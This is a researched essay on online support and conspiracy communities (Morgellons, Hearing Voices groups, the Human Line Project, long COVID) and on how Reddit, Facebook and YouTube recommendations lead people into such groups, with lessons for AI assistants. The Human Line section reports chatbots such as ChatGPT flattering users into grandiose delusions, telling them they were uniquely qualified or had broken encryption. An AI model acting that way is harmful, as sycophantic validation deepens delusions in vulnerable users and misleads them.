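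The label also offered an alternative to delusional infestation, a diagnosis that few people want. Psychiatrists who use that term accept that the itching is real but think the patient is wrong about the cause, and many patients take it as an insult. Doctors have tried gentler names, such as Ekbom syndrome, but the British psychiatrist Peter Lepping and others told Undark that patients look these up and discover the connection with delusions. An assistant with web search would help them discover it faster.

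Belief in infestation is much older than the website. *Skin Deep*, a case report, notes that earlier patients believed they had scabies, typhus or pests, while later patients described threads and fibres. The website could have changed what people thought was in their skin without increasing the number who thought something was there, much as gangstalking forums supplied the term "V2K".

### A letter about one patient

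The best-known psychiatric argument that the internet had spread the belief appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in December 2008. *Delusional Parasitosis Facilitated by Web-Based Dissemination* (Vila-Rodriguez and MacEwan, 2008) describes "Mr. M", a 57-year-old man with schizophrenia who had come to a detoxification centre for dependence on crack cocaine. Red patches had been present on his skin for three to four years, and a dermatologist had diagnosed a delusion of parasitosis. Mr. M insisted that a parasite was responsible and said he had learned from the internet that the condition was called Morgellons. The clinical team searched for the word and found the foundation's website, which by then had more than 12,000 registered families.

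The case shows that a person with a psychotic illness can find a name for their symptoms online and use it to reject a diagnosis. It can't show that the internet gave him the belief, because the letter does not say whether he suspected a parasite before he searched, and cocaine can itself cause delusional infestation. The letter doesn't mention any contact between him and other believers either. Vila-Rodriguez and MacEwan also see online communities like this one as a challenge to the subculture clause.

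### The argument for an infection

Harvey and colleagues studied 25 adults who had diagnosed themselves with Morgellons before coming to the clinic. They report fatigue, rapid pulses and signs of inflammation, and conclude that Morgellons is a physical illness, probably infectious, that often leads to delusions in adults. Twenty-three of the 25 already had a psychiatric diagnosis, most often bipolar disorder. They argue that the skin symptoms had come first or at the same time, so the infection could have caused the mental illness. That order of events is possible, but the study had no comparison group. It also admitted only patients "convinced of chronic parasite infestation", so it could not show whether people with the same physical signs usually have that conviction.

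The leading candidate is *Borrelia*, the spiral bacterium that causes Lyme disease. *Exploring the association between Morgellons disease and Lyme disease* (2015) reports DNA evidence of *Borrelia* in 24 of 25 volunteers, and live bacteria grown from the skin or blood of some. The laboratories worked with coded samples, which reduces the risk that technicians saw what they expected. But five of the volunteers had already appeared in earlier case studies, and the controls were limited. For one of the DNA tests, they were water, normal foreskin, and normal skin from two Lyme patients and one Morgellons patient. To link the bacterium to Morgellons in particular, researchers would need to look just as hard for it in people with other long-lasting sores.

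None of the participants in the federal study tested positive on the confirmatory blood test for Lyme disease. Supporters do not consider this conclusive, because the 2015 paper reports infection regardless of blood test results. The two studies' findings on the fibres are similar. The 2015 paper identifies them as keratin and collagen, proteins the body makes, and Pearson and colleagues also found mostly protein, though they interpreted it as loose skin.

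The main reply was *Morgellons disease etiology and therapeutic approach* (2021), a systematic review by the dermatologist Steven Feldman and colleagues. Of the sixteen articles on causes, more supported a psychiatric explanation than an infectious one, though all sixteen reported only correlations. According to Undark, the review also found that the same few researchers had written most of the papers in favour of infection, often about the same small group of patients, and that no independent team had replicated the results. One reader commented under the Undark article that Oklahoma State had now replicated them. But the work in question, *Molecular analysis of the systemic dermatoses of Morgellons disease* (Rice and Wymore, 2023), is a conference poster whose abstract sets out a hypothesis and gives no results. An assistant that chose sources by title could easily mistake it for a replication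 too.

Huang and colleagues examined Wikipedia editors' arguments over such papers. The discussion ran from August 2006 to August 2024 and included many people who had diagnosed themselves. Supporters wanted the article to give infection and delusion equal space. Other editors replied, in effect, that this would be false balance, and that a view held by a few researchers should get proportionately little space. They also preferred review articles to single experiments, so they kept out the papers on *Borrelia*. In 2013 one editor who opposed including the papers still expected good enough sources to appear within two or three years, but the 2021 review suggests that they did not.

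Huang and colleagues think doctors could show this discussion to patients who distrust medical journals, because anyone can read the reasoning in it. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would persuade them. The contributors were self-selected and often anonymous, and may not be typical of patients.

### Harm and treatment

The same contributors most often reported taking long courses of tetracycline antibiotics, including one approved only for animals, and the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. One contributor said the whole household had needed treatment. In 2008, the CDC's *Unexplained Dermopathy (aka "Morgellons")* warned that some websites were selling cures and implying that the agency supported them.

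Some people with this complaint also injure themselves. *Perceived Conjunctival Foreign Material Egress in Morgellons Disease*, a case study, lists tweezers, needles, nail clippers and toothpicks among the tools patients use to dig out fibres. Mindru and colleagues describe people with delusional infestation who put toxic substances on their skin, set fire to their belongings or attempted suicide. In *Morgellons Disease Treated as a Psychosomatic Condition*, a 45-year-old man told emergency staff, "I'd rather be dead than feel like this." He had asked for a psychiatric evaluation himself, so not everyone with this complaint refuses one.

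No study appears to have compared patients who joined the online community with similar patients who did not, so it is hard to say how much of this harm comes from the community. People with delusional infestation can injure their skin without ever hearing of Morgellons. A community could more easily affect which remedies they try and how long they put off others. Lepping believes that doctors who treat the condition as an infection mean well but delay effective care. He and his colleagues can persuade only about half of their own patients to take antipsychotic medication.

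Low-dose antipsychotics have the best evidence of any treatment, according to the 2021 review. DermNet's *Morgellons disease*, a reference page for clinicians, says the doses are usually much lower than those for schizophrenia and recommends skin care alongside them. It reports no evidence on psychotherapy. A 2024 study by Lepping and colleagues found amisulpride the most effective drug, but Undark cites a 2025 review that found no randomised trials of treatments for Morgellons. The evidence therefore favours antipsychotics over antibiotics, but it is not strong.

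Doctors should first look for another cause. Mindru and colleagues list vitamin B12 deficiency, thyroid disease, diabetes and several prescription drugs among the possibilities. According to a 2008 *Washington Post* article quoted on the forum Metabunk, the Mayo Clinic admitted 175 people diagnosed with delusions of parasitosis over five years, and after thorough evaluation doctors found a real cause for the itching in half of them. Lepping's clinic in Liverpool has found a parasite responsible only once in 14 years. Patients with this diagnosis may quite often have a physical problem, but parasites are almost never the cause.

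### Dismissal by doctors

People with Morgellons have sores that need care, and they keep looking for someone to provide it. In one study cited by Undark, patients with delusional parasitosis had seen an average of six physicians before they went to a clinic or emergency room. Targeted individuals on the gangstalking forums, by contrast, may have nothing physical for a doctor to treat and may count doctors among their persecutors.

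Many say that those doctors dismissed them. Rachel Pawelczyk, a patient of Keller's, travelled thousands of miles between clinics after her internist told her that the condition was psychiatric. These are patients' recollections, and "dismissed" can describe a doctor who barely looked at the skin or one who looked carefully and disagreed. In a 2018 survey, three quarters of doctors reported feeling stressed when treating such patients, and more than a third said that patients had accused them of a wrong diagnosis or wrong tests. Even so, a patient who leaves with no explanation, or with one that sounds like an insult, has an obvious reason to look for one elsewhere. The search is more appealing because some patient groups have been right when their doctors were wrong.

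Keller does not take sides on the cause. When patients press him to name the organism, he turns the conversation to treatment and getting their lives back. Lepping's clinic tests for infection and assesses mental health, and avoids the word "delusional" unless a patient asks. An assistant could draw on both approaches by taking the itching seriously, declining to confirm a parasite, and suggesting a dermatologist and a review of the user's medicines before suggesting any group. Nobody has tested this, but it might have helped Elizabeth, another of Keller's patients, who began to suspect her hardwood floors and covered them with insecticide. Her provider had raised her dose of Adderall, a stimulant, in the year her symptoms began, and she told Undark that stopping it, along with an antidepressant, was a "big step in the right direction".

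## Online groups that help members, and groups that proved right

In the 1980s, people who heard voices complained, as Morgellons patients do, that doctors dismissed what they said about their own experience. In the Netherlands, a patient named Patsy Hague persuaded her psychiatrist, Marius Romme, that her voices were real to her and meant something. According to Understanding Voices' *Hearing Voices Groups*, Romme and the researcher Sandra Escher built on his conversations with Hague to start the Hearing Voices Movement, which now has self-help groups around the world. Many people who attend have a diagnosis of psychosis, so the groups can be used to test the assumption that such people will make one another worse if they meet.

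### Groups for people who hear voices

A facilitator runs each meeting, usually someone who hears voices, a mental health worker, or one of each. Members talk about their voices, how they cope, or whatever else is on their minds, and nobody has to speak. The groups treat no explanation as more valid than another, so one member may attribute the voices to childhood trauma, another to illness and a third to spirits. Members of a gangstalking forum, by contrast, share an explanation for their experiences.

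An assistant could plausibly send the same person to either kind of group, depending on their wording. It might link them to a Hearing Voices group if they say "I hear voices when I'm alone", but to people who blame transmitters if they have already picked up the term "voice to skull".

A drawback of valuing every explanation is that a group has no particular reason to dispute a member's theory about the neighbours. Branitsky, Morrison and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Staff and voice hearer perspectives on Hearing Voices Groups in the NHS* that the groups' ethos may at times be "antithetical" to that of mental health services.

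*Assessing the Impact and Effectiveness of Hearing Voices Network Self-Help Groups* (Longden, Read and Dillon, 2017) was the first systematic survey of the groups' members. The researchers sent questionnaires to 62 groups in England and received 101 replies, 90 of them from people diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Respondents agreed most strongly that it was useful to meet other voice hearers, that the group gave them support they could not get elsewhere, and that it felt safe. They also said it had improved their confidence, relationships and hope. About a third had found it distressing at times. On average, respondents said the group had made no difference to their use of medication, which is some reassurance against the fear that such groups talk people out of treatment.

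The survey probably makes the groups look more helpful than they are. It received fewer than two replies per group, missed people who had left after a meeting or two, and relied on members' own estimates of what the group had done for them.

*Online Hearing Voices Peer Support Groups* (Branitsky, Bowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which nine patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) joined a weekly video group for six months and were given standard questionnaires before and after. None dropped out. Of the seven who completed the final questionnaires, six felt more hopeful, but the scores for loneliness, recovery and the impact of voices showed no clear change. Four of the seven had found the group distressing at times. There were also two psychiatric admissions and two episodes of suicidal thinking during the study. One of these four events happened before the group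 started, and the researchers judged that the group had caused none of them. With nine people and no comparison group, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit or harm.

Branitsky and colleagues also cite a US pilot in which 29 people attended online groups for 16 weeks. Afterwards, their voices distressed them less and seemed less powerful and less malevolent. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a delusion, because believing that a voice is all-powerful and hostile is close to believing that one is being persecuted. Akouri-Shan, Leathem and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 veterans from the same programme for *A qualitative analysis of experiences in veteran voices and visions groups*. All of them had prescriptions for antipsychotics and continued to receive their usual care, so the groups did not replace treatment. Some had trouble with unwanted advice, pressure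 to share and their own suspicion of the others.

*The effectiveness of peer support for individuals with mental illness* pooled 28 randomised trials of peer support, with 4,152 participants, and found that it improved clinical recovery by 0.19 standard deviations. The average person with peer support did better than about 58% of people without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect on personal recovery was slightly smaller, and there was no clear effect on functional recovery. The trials covered many disorders and kinds of support, so they provide little evidence about an online group that a user finds through an assistant.

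Average results also hide people for whom joining a group is a mistake. The Mental Elf's *'Hearing Voices' and self-help groups* describes a woman's visit to a hearing voices group in 2017, while she was a patient on a psychiatric ward. Her hallucinations intensified until the room was full of staring faces. Then she spoke, several people nodded, and she felt understood. She went to few more sessions because the group "seemed to confirm and expand what I needed to diminish".

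### The Human Line Project

In spring 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a businessman in Quebec, spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit. He told NPR (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026) that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and received about ten replies, six of which described a death or a hospital stay. A handful of people began to talk on Reddit and later moved to a Discord group run by Brisson's organisation, the Human Line Project. Members call their episodes "spirals", not to be confused with Spiralism, a movement that grew out of conversations with chatbots.

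The group had around two dozen active members in July 2025. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* later counted more than 300 members across two groups, one for people who had spiralled and one for their friends and relatives. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400 members, but only around 20 attend the video meetings in a given week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the group reaches very few of those who might need it.

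Members test what they believed mainly by comparing their experiences. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, thought he and ChatGPT were teaching language models empathy, and the chatbot had told him he was uniquely qualified for this. Then he saw a television report about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto whom ChatGPT had convinced that his new mathematics could break encryption. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes how Nicholls recognised the chatbot's claims and contacted Brooks, who added him to the group. New members now write an introduction and read other people's, and many discover that a chatbot had told strangers they were special too. Early on, members also went through transcripts together and taught themselves how language models work.

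Targeted individuals compare notes as well, and may become more convinced. A possible reason is that someone who thinks they alone have made a discovery has reason to doubt it when a hundred others report the same thing, whereas someone who believes in a worldwide stalking operation would expect to find other victims. If this is right, meeting fellow believers could weaken a grandiose delusion and strengthen a persecutory one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that the Human Line's approach would work for gangstalking. Brooks himself finds spiritual and conspiratorial delusions harder to shift than mathematical ones, which a person can sometimes check.

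Members also disagree with one another. James, a moderator who once spent $900 on equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, told NPR that he valued the "friction" after months with a chatbot that agreed with everything. Some of that friction comes from relatives, who can find it painful to hear a newcomer speak fondly of a bot like the one that ended their marriage. The moderators have given families their own channels, but relatives and chatbot users still share most of the server.

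Admission used to be easier, and several people joined in the middle of a crisis, posted long messages written by a chatbot, and argued that their discoveries were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call first. This protects members but may keep out the people who are most convinced. Brisson and Brooks say that the group does best with people who have already begun to doubt. The best-known accounts fit this. Brooks lost faith after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him his discovery was impossible, and James lost faith after reading a newspaper article about Brooks. In both cases, the group helped with the aftermath.

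It is not known whether members recover faster than they would have alone. The largest source of data is a form on the project's website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues studied 185 reports of harm from this form in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the reports, and grandiose beliefs (58) were more common than persecutory ones (35). Only eight reports mentioned recovery, but this is not a recovery rate, because people were using the form to report harm, they did not have to be members of the group, and the version for relatives had no question about recovery. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis independently.

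The project also has a stake in the explanation that chatbots caused the harm. It works with lawyers who are suing OpenAI, and Brooks, the project's first employee, is one of the plaintiffs. Members may well be right that a chatbot harmed them, but about a third of the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, and Morrin and colleagues say their data can't establish what the chatbots caused. A support group for people who have given up one belief can still adopt another without examining it closely.

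### Long COVID

In early 2020 the official view was that most people with mild COVID-19 would recover in about two weeks. Many did not, and they began to find one another online. *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* (McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) reports that an April article by Fiona Lowenstein in the *New York Times* brought thousands of people to her organisation's support group. On 11 May, a team made up entirely of patients published a survey that listed more than 50 lasting symptoms. Nine days later Elisa Perego, an archaeologist from Lombardy, used the hashtag "#LongCovid" on Twitter to describe an illness that came back in phases.

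*How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021) traces what happened next. In May, the World Health Organization's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, was asked about people with symptoms lasting many weeks and said there was "very little evidence" of persistent illness. By 19 June she had acknowledged that some patients with mild cases had lingering effects. On 9 July a journal article reported that 87.4% of a group of hospital patients still had at least one symptom after 60 days. The same day Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, cited patients' online chat groups as evidence. The *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, ran a feature on "long Covid" five days later, and on 21 August the head of the WHO met patient advocates. The WHO's formal definition now requires symptoms to persist for three months with no alternative diagnosis.

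Callard and Perego both had long Covid, and Perego coined the name, so they are not neutral about its history. But the dates in their account are easy to check, and they show a problem with having an assistant rely only on official sources. In May 2020, such an assistant could have told a user who had been ill for seven weeks that there was little evidence of their condition, without mentioning that patients had just published a survey of it.

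Long Covid patients had several advantages over those with Morgellons. Their illness followed an infection that everyone accepted was real, and there were a great many of them. Some were doctors. Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases, described his seven weeks of illness in the *BMJ*, and other patients took the article to their appointments. Many patients also used the term "long Covid" because it left the cause open, whereas leading supporters of Morgellons blamed an infection that independent researchers have not confirmed.

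The patients were right about the illness, but their survey probably underestimated how many people recover quickly. It put the chance of full recovery by day 50 at under 20%, but people who recover quickly rarely join a support group or fill in its survey. A much larger study that tracked symptoms through an app suggested that about one person in ten still had symptoms after three weeks. The cause is still uncertain, and *Long COVID-19 in Spain* reports that there is no curative treatment.

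Long COVID is also an example chosen with hindsight. No one has counted how many of the patient communities that doctors doubted proved right, so a user can't infer much from doctors doubting theirs. An assistant can still say that other people report the same symptoms and that the cause is unknown. In May 2020, it could have truthfully said this about long COVID without endorsing anyone's theory.

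### What an outsider can check

These cases suggest that one thing to check before joining or recommending a group is how members respond when someone questions its main explanation. Hearing Voices groups already have several explanations, and the Human Line exists partly to encourage doubt, although someone who doubted that chatbots were to blame might be less welcome there. On the gangstalking forum that Lustig and colleagues studied, members questioned the details but seldom the stalking itself. An outsider can check how a group handles doubt by reading a few threads. This test is based on comparing a handful of very different groups, since no study has measured whether members do better where doubt is welcome.

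More evidence supports asking whether a group discourages treatment, though that evidence is indirect. For example, low-dose antipsychotics help some people with delusional infestation, so a group that persuades someone with the condition to refuse them is probably doing harm. Hearing Voices members, by contrast, mostly stayed in contact with services. Complaints about doctors are a poor guide, because members of good groups complain too, and complaining is very different from telling a stranger to stop taking medication. In *‘It was like a little family’* (Branitsky, Bowe and colleagues, 2026), a woman called Rita recalled in an interview that when she tried to discuss her voices, people insisted that she "top up" her medication.

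Moderation is the easiest feature to check. The British mental health charity Mind runs a peer forum whose *community guidelines* say that around 20 moderators cover the site in shifts from 8am until midnight. It is less clear who the moderators should be. Longden and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between groups run by voice hearers, by professionals, and by both together. The numbers were small, and satisfaction is not the same as safety, but the result does not support limiting moderation to professionals.

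Some control over who joins seems to matter. The Human Line added its video calls after running into trouble. In the NHS trial, half of the 38 referrals came through social media, and the researchers concluded that all 19 were fraudulent. Two of the impostors had consented to take part before anyone noticed.

It takes judgement to tell whether members can leave a group easily. Understanding Voices tells newcomers that "it's fine not to come back", and attendance in the NHS trial ranged from 5 sessions to all 23. But people who have left a group no longer post in it, so an outsider will rarely hear from them. When a Human Line member goes back to their chatbot, the moderators get in touch to say that they can return to the group. A person in crisis may need that contact, but it can look controlling if the person wants to leave.

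Distrusting a group in which someone sells a remedy is also a matter of judgement, since none of these studies compared groups with and without something to sell, but few people would argue with it. A website that sells cures for Morgellons, for example, has a reason to keep its customers convinced that they have the disease. The test should extend to other interests, such as the Human Line's lawsuits, which are a reason for disclosure but hardly a reason to avoid the group.

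An assistant would not always be able to check a group for these features before recommending it. It could read the gangstalking forum, which is open to anyone, but not the Human Line's server, which is open only to people the moderators have met.

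## How people came to join conspiracy groups on Reddit and Facebook

Social media platforms suggested groups to users long before AI assistants could. They typically recommend a group because people with similar interests or memberships have joined it, regardless of what its members believe. Researchers have studied these recommendation systems much more closely than they have studied assistants, but they have mostly looked at conspiracy theories and political videos rather than delusions.

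Researchers disagree about whether people join conspiracy groups mainly because a platform shows them the groups (supply) or mainly because they were already looking for something similar and would have found it anyway (demand). The same disagreement applies to an AI assistant that names a forum.

### Who joined on Reddit

Reddit is divided into subreddits, which are forums on particular subjects. For *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, Shruti Phadke, Mattia Samory and Tanushree Mitra started with 657 subreddits and had two people read posts from each. They kept 56 that both readers agreed hosted conspiracy theories. Some were general, such as r/conspiracy, and others covered a single subject, such as a hollow earth. Of the 56, r/TargetedEnergyWeapons is probably the closest to the gangstalking forums.

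About 740,000 people had posted in at least one of the 56 conspiracy communities. The researchers selected 30,325 who had posted more than the typical member, had used Reddit for at least two years and had enough earlier activity to study. They matched each of these joiners with a user who had never posted in any of the 56 but had started on Reddit in the same month, posted about as often and used similar subreddits. They then compared about 6 million posts and comments that joiners and non-joiners had made in the six months before the joiner's first conspiracy post.

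The researchers first tried to tell the two groups apart using individual factors, such as angry or anxious language and activity in a narrow range of subreddits. They then added six social dimensions, one at a time, and measured how much each improved the model's fit.

| Social dimension | What the researchers measured | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Contact with existing members of the conspiracy forums | 75% |
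| Self-selection | Posts that moderators removed or readers voted down, and changes in how often the user posted | 19% |
| Reputation | How long those members had been on Reddit and how well others rated them | 8% |
| Information | Who replied to whom, and how quickly | 7% |
| Emotion | Emotional words, and how closely the two sides matched | 5% |
| Group polarisation | Pronouns such as "we" and "they", and how closely the two sides matched | 5% |

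The best single predictor of joining was the share of a user's replies, sent or received, that were exchanged with existing members. These exchanges took place elsewhere on Reddit, since the joiners had not yet posted in the conspiracy forums. The average share was about 6%. In the study, a share five percentage points higher was associated with nearly five times the odds of joining, with the other factors held constant. Merely appearing in the same thread as a member was a much weaker predictor.

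Phadke and her co-authors also emphasise marginalisation. Joiners had more posts removed and voted down than non-joiners did, but each of these was a fairly weak predictor, weaker than a negative tone in the user's own writing. Other users may also have voted the posts down for already being hostile or conspiratorial. Joiners' posting increased over the six months relative to that of non-joiners, so they had not withdrawn from Reddit.

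With all the social factors included, the model classified 73% of users correctly, compared with 64% using individual factors alone and roughly 50% by guessing. It did about equally well for people who joined general forums and people who joined specialised ones, which is some reason to think the findings could apply to a forum about energy weapons.

The study can't show that contact with members caused anyone to join. Members may have drawn people in, or people already becoming interested in conspiracy theories may have started spending time where members were talking. Matching users by their earlier subreddits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people's interests can change in six months. *Among Us* (2025), a study of how conspiracy theorists write on ordinary subreddits, cites earlier research by Klein and colleagues in which future members already wrote differently before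 their first post in a conspiracy forum. This suggests that at least some of the interest came first. The 2020 study also counts only people who posted, so it leaves out those who read a forum for months without posting.

Reddit's software does not seem to have helped people much in finding these groups. When the researchers searched the site for "conspiracy", it suggested 236 subreddits, many of them irrelevant. The first ten included r/todayilearned, a forum for interesting facts. An AI assistant that interpreted the request correctly could suggest much more relevant groups, with good or bad effects.

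### What happened after they joined

In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, the same three researchers later followed people who had already joined (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2022). They examined 169 million contributions by 36,000 Reddit users and found four patterns of involvement. People whose involvement stayed high or kept rising moved through stages of radicalisation. *Among Us* describes this process as gradually taking on a community's norms and vocabulary, much as newcomers to gangstalking forums do.

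Other people became less involved. They kept to specialised conspiracy topics, took part in a wider range of other groups and conformed less to the conspiracy forums. Those other groups may have helped them leave, or losing interest may have given them more time for those groups.

Members who voice doubt may be among those most likely to leave. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) builds on earlier observations that doubt and deliberation play a role when people disengage from conspiracy discussions. The researchers used openly identified bots to reply to posts in climate-denial communities on Reddit, to find out whether the communities' insider language could be used to contest their ideas. An assistant would need to recognise doubt, because someone who asks about a forum may be a member looking for a way out.

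### Facebook and the 64% figure

Facebook had far more influence over which groups people saw. In 2019 it redesigned its app around Groups, its forums for like-minded users, and gave them a central place in its recommendations. But its own staff had warned in a 2016 internal presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", as Horwitz (2021) reports in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* (2020), most of these joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

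Both accounts rely on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting of the presentation, so they do not confirm each other. Horwitz does not explain how the researcher defined an extremist group or decided that someone had joined because of a recommendation. It is also unclear whether the figure covered all of Facebook or mainly the large German political groups that the presentation discussed. Facebook responded that it had fixed the recommendation problems. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, a public reply to the newspaper, Rosen (2020) complained that the *Journal* had ignored the company's efforts, including new limits on recommending groups, but did not dispute the 64%. The figure is therefore probably a genuine internal estimate made by an unknown method.

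Even an accurate count would not show that 64% of these people joined because of Facebook. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks tends to overstate the effect of the recommendation. Someone who clicked on a suggested extremist group might likewise have found it through a search or a friend. The count could also understate the effect, because a person who joined through a recommendation could then invite friends, whose joins would presumably not be counted. The 64% is good evidence that recommendations were a major route into these groups in 2016, but it does not show how many members the groups would have had without them.

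The researcher Nina Jankowicz told Horwitz that Facebook's recommendations could take a user from an alternative-health group to an anti-lockdown group and then to a militia group in a few clicks. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, quoted another researcher, Renée DiResta, calling the recommendation engine "a conspiracy correlation index". Facebook's staff also ran tests, including one called "Carol's Journey", which the company played down as "a study of a hypothetical user". The user was indeed hypothetical, so the test could show what the software recommended but not whether a real person would accept the recommendations.

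### What Facebook stopped recommending

In March 2019, Facebook said it would stop recommending groups that contained vaccine misinformation. In September 2020, it began removing all health groups from its recommendations so that people would get health information from authoritative sources. Alison (2020) acknowledged in *Our Latest Steps to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that health groups could also provide support in difficult times. Users could still search for these groups or invite friends to them. The company also stopped recommending groups linked to QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and made them harder to find in searches.

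Before the US election that November, Facebook told Congress that it had stopped recommending political groups as well. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, it made the bans on recommending health and political groups permanent and stopped promoting groups less than 21 days old. In March, Alison (2021) announced in *Changes to Keep Facebook Groups Safe* that Facebook would extend the political ban beyond the United States and warn users before they joined a group that had broken the rules.

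The bans did not work as promised. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) reports that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to a panel of its users were political. Facebook's software classified a group by its last seven days of content, so a political group that discussed something else for a week could be recommended again. About 12% of the list of political groups changed in this way, and these changes accounted for almost 90% of the political group recommendations that users saw. Some servers and phones also used lists that were a day or two out of date.

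After Facebook investigated, recommendations of political groups almost disappeared, but they soon came back. Between February and June 2021, just under a third of the panel's 2,315 members received at least one. The Markup classified groups by their names, rules and descriptions as well as their posts, so it counted some that Facebook's filter would have missed. The Markup found similar problems with Facebook's ban on recommending health groups (*Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn't*, 2021).

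These investigations measured what Facebook recommended, not how many people joined. The best-known evidence on joining suggests that a popular group can grow without recommendations. "Stop the Steal", a group that disputed the 2020 election result, reached 361,000 members in less than 24 hours with no promotion from Facebook's algorithms. But it formed during a national crisis, when many people were looking for such a group and had friends to invite. A small forum about an unusual belief has neither advantage, so recommendations could affect its growth much more.

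Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since reversed the political ban. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, lists "Groups You Should Join" as a place where political content may appear. This is one of the two features that reportedly led to most cases of people joining extremist groups in 2016, although its software has probably changed a good deal since.

### The evidence from YouTube

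YouTube recommends videos rather than groups, but researchers have compared supply and demand there in more detail. Many early studies blamed the recommendation software. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the software. In one, users could get from videos made to oppose extremism to extremist material within two clicks, presumably because both covered the same subject.

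In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less of what it called borderline content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied what people watched afterwards. They recruited 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw in the second half of 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. About 85% of the views came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Viewers of these channels also tended to have scored high on hostile sexism or racial resentment, many of them in a 2018 survey, two years before the researchers tracked their viewing.

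Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead people to more extreme content than they set out to watch. They counted cases where a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel while subscribed to no channel of that kind. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of all video visits. About half of the views of extremist videos came from links outside YouTube, such as those on other social media sites. These findings support the demand view, but the researchers call their rabbit-hole figure a lower bound. They also point out that YouTube may have radicalised the most susceptible people before 2019. Some subscribers may have first found their channels through a recommendation.

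Another audit makes the risk look larger. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used automated accounts that followed trails of recommendations. It found that channels in categories such as "Conspiracy" and "QAnon" supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, but that over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one. The 32% and the 3% can both be correct, because the first measures what YouTube offered to accounts that kept clicking and the second measures what real people accepted.

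### Separating supply from demand

Neither kind of study can settle the dispute alone, because records of real viewing do not show what people would have watched without the recommendations, and automated accounts have no preferences of their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, many of whom watched a lot of far-right content, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion.

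On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences, at least after 2019.

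This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing committed viewers further to the extreme. It is less informative about how they became committed, because the study started from their existing viewing histories, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. The bots also chose videos mechanically, whereas a real person can pick the one alarming video from a list of twenty.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations on real people. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. In the main design, some participants received suggestions that mostly agreed with the last video they had watched, while others received an even mix. The suggestions changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes to gun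 control or the minimum wage. But the first video had some effect on political moderates, which might mean that an initial suggestion matters most to people who have not made up their minds. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups, which would include people prone to delusions.

The clearest test for groups would be for a platform to turn off recommendations for a random sample of users and follow everyone for months. Researchers would need to count joins to any group with the same belief, since someone who never saw a recommendation might find a similar group by searching. They would also need to measure changes in people's beliefs and wellbeing, because joining a group is not in itself harmful. An assistant's developer could run a safer version by randomly varying which of several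 acceptable groups the assistant named first. That would show how much the assistant influences users' choices without sending anyone to a forum the developer already considered dangerous.

### What carries over to an assistant

The Reddit finding about direct exchanges is the most relevant to an assistant that introduces people one to one, because an introduction would create the kind of contact that best predicted joining. A link to a thread would only give the user something to read. If contact helps to cause joining, an introduction could be considerably more likely than a link to lead a user to join. The finding on marginalisation is weaker, but it gives an assistant a reason not to respond with scorn. Phadke and her co-authors worry that overly rigid moderation could drive people into fringe groups, and an assistant that lectured a frightened user might have a similar effect, though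 nobody seems to have tested this.

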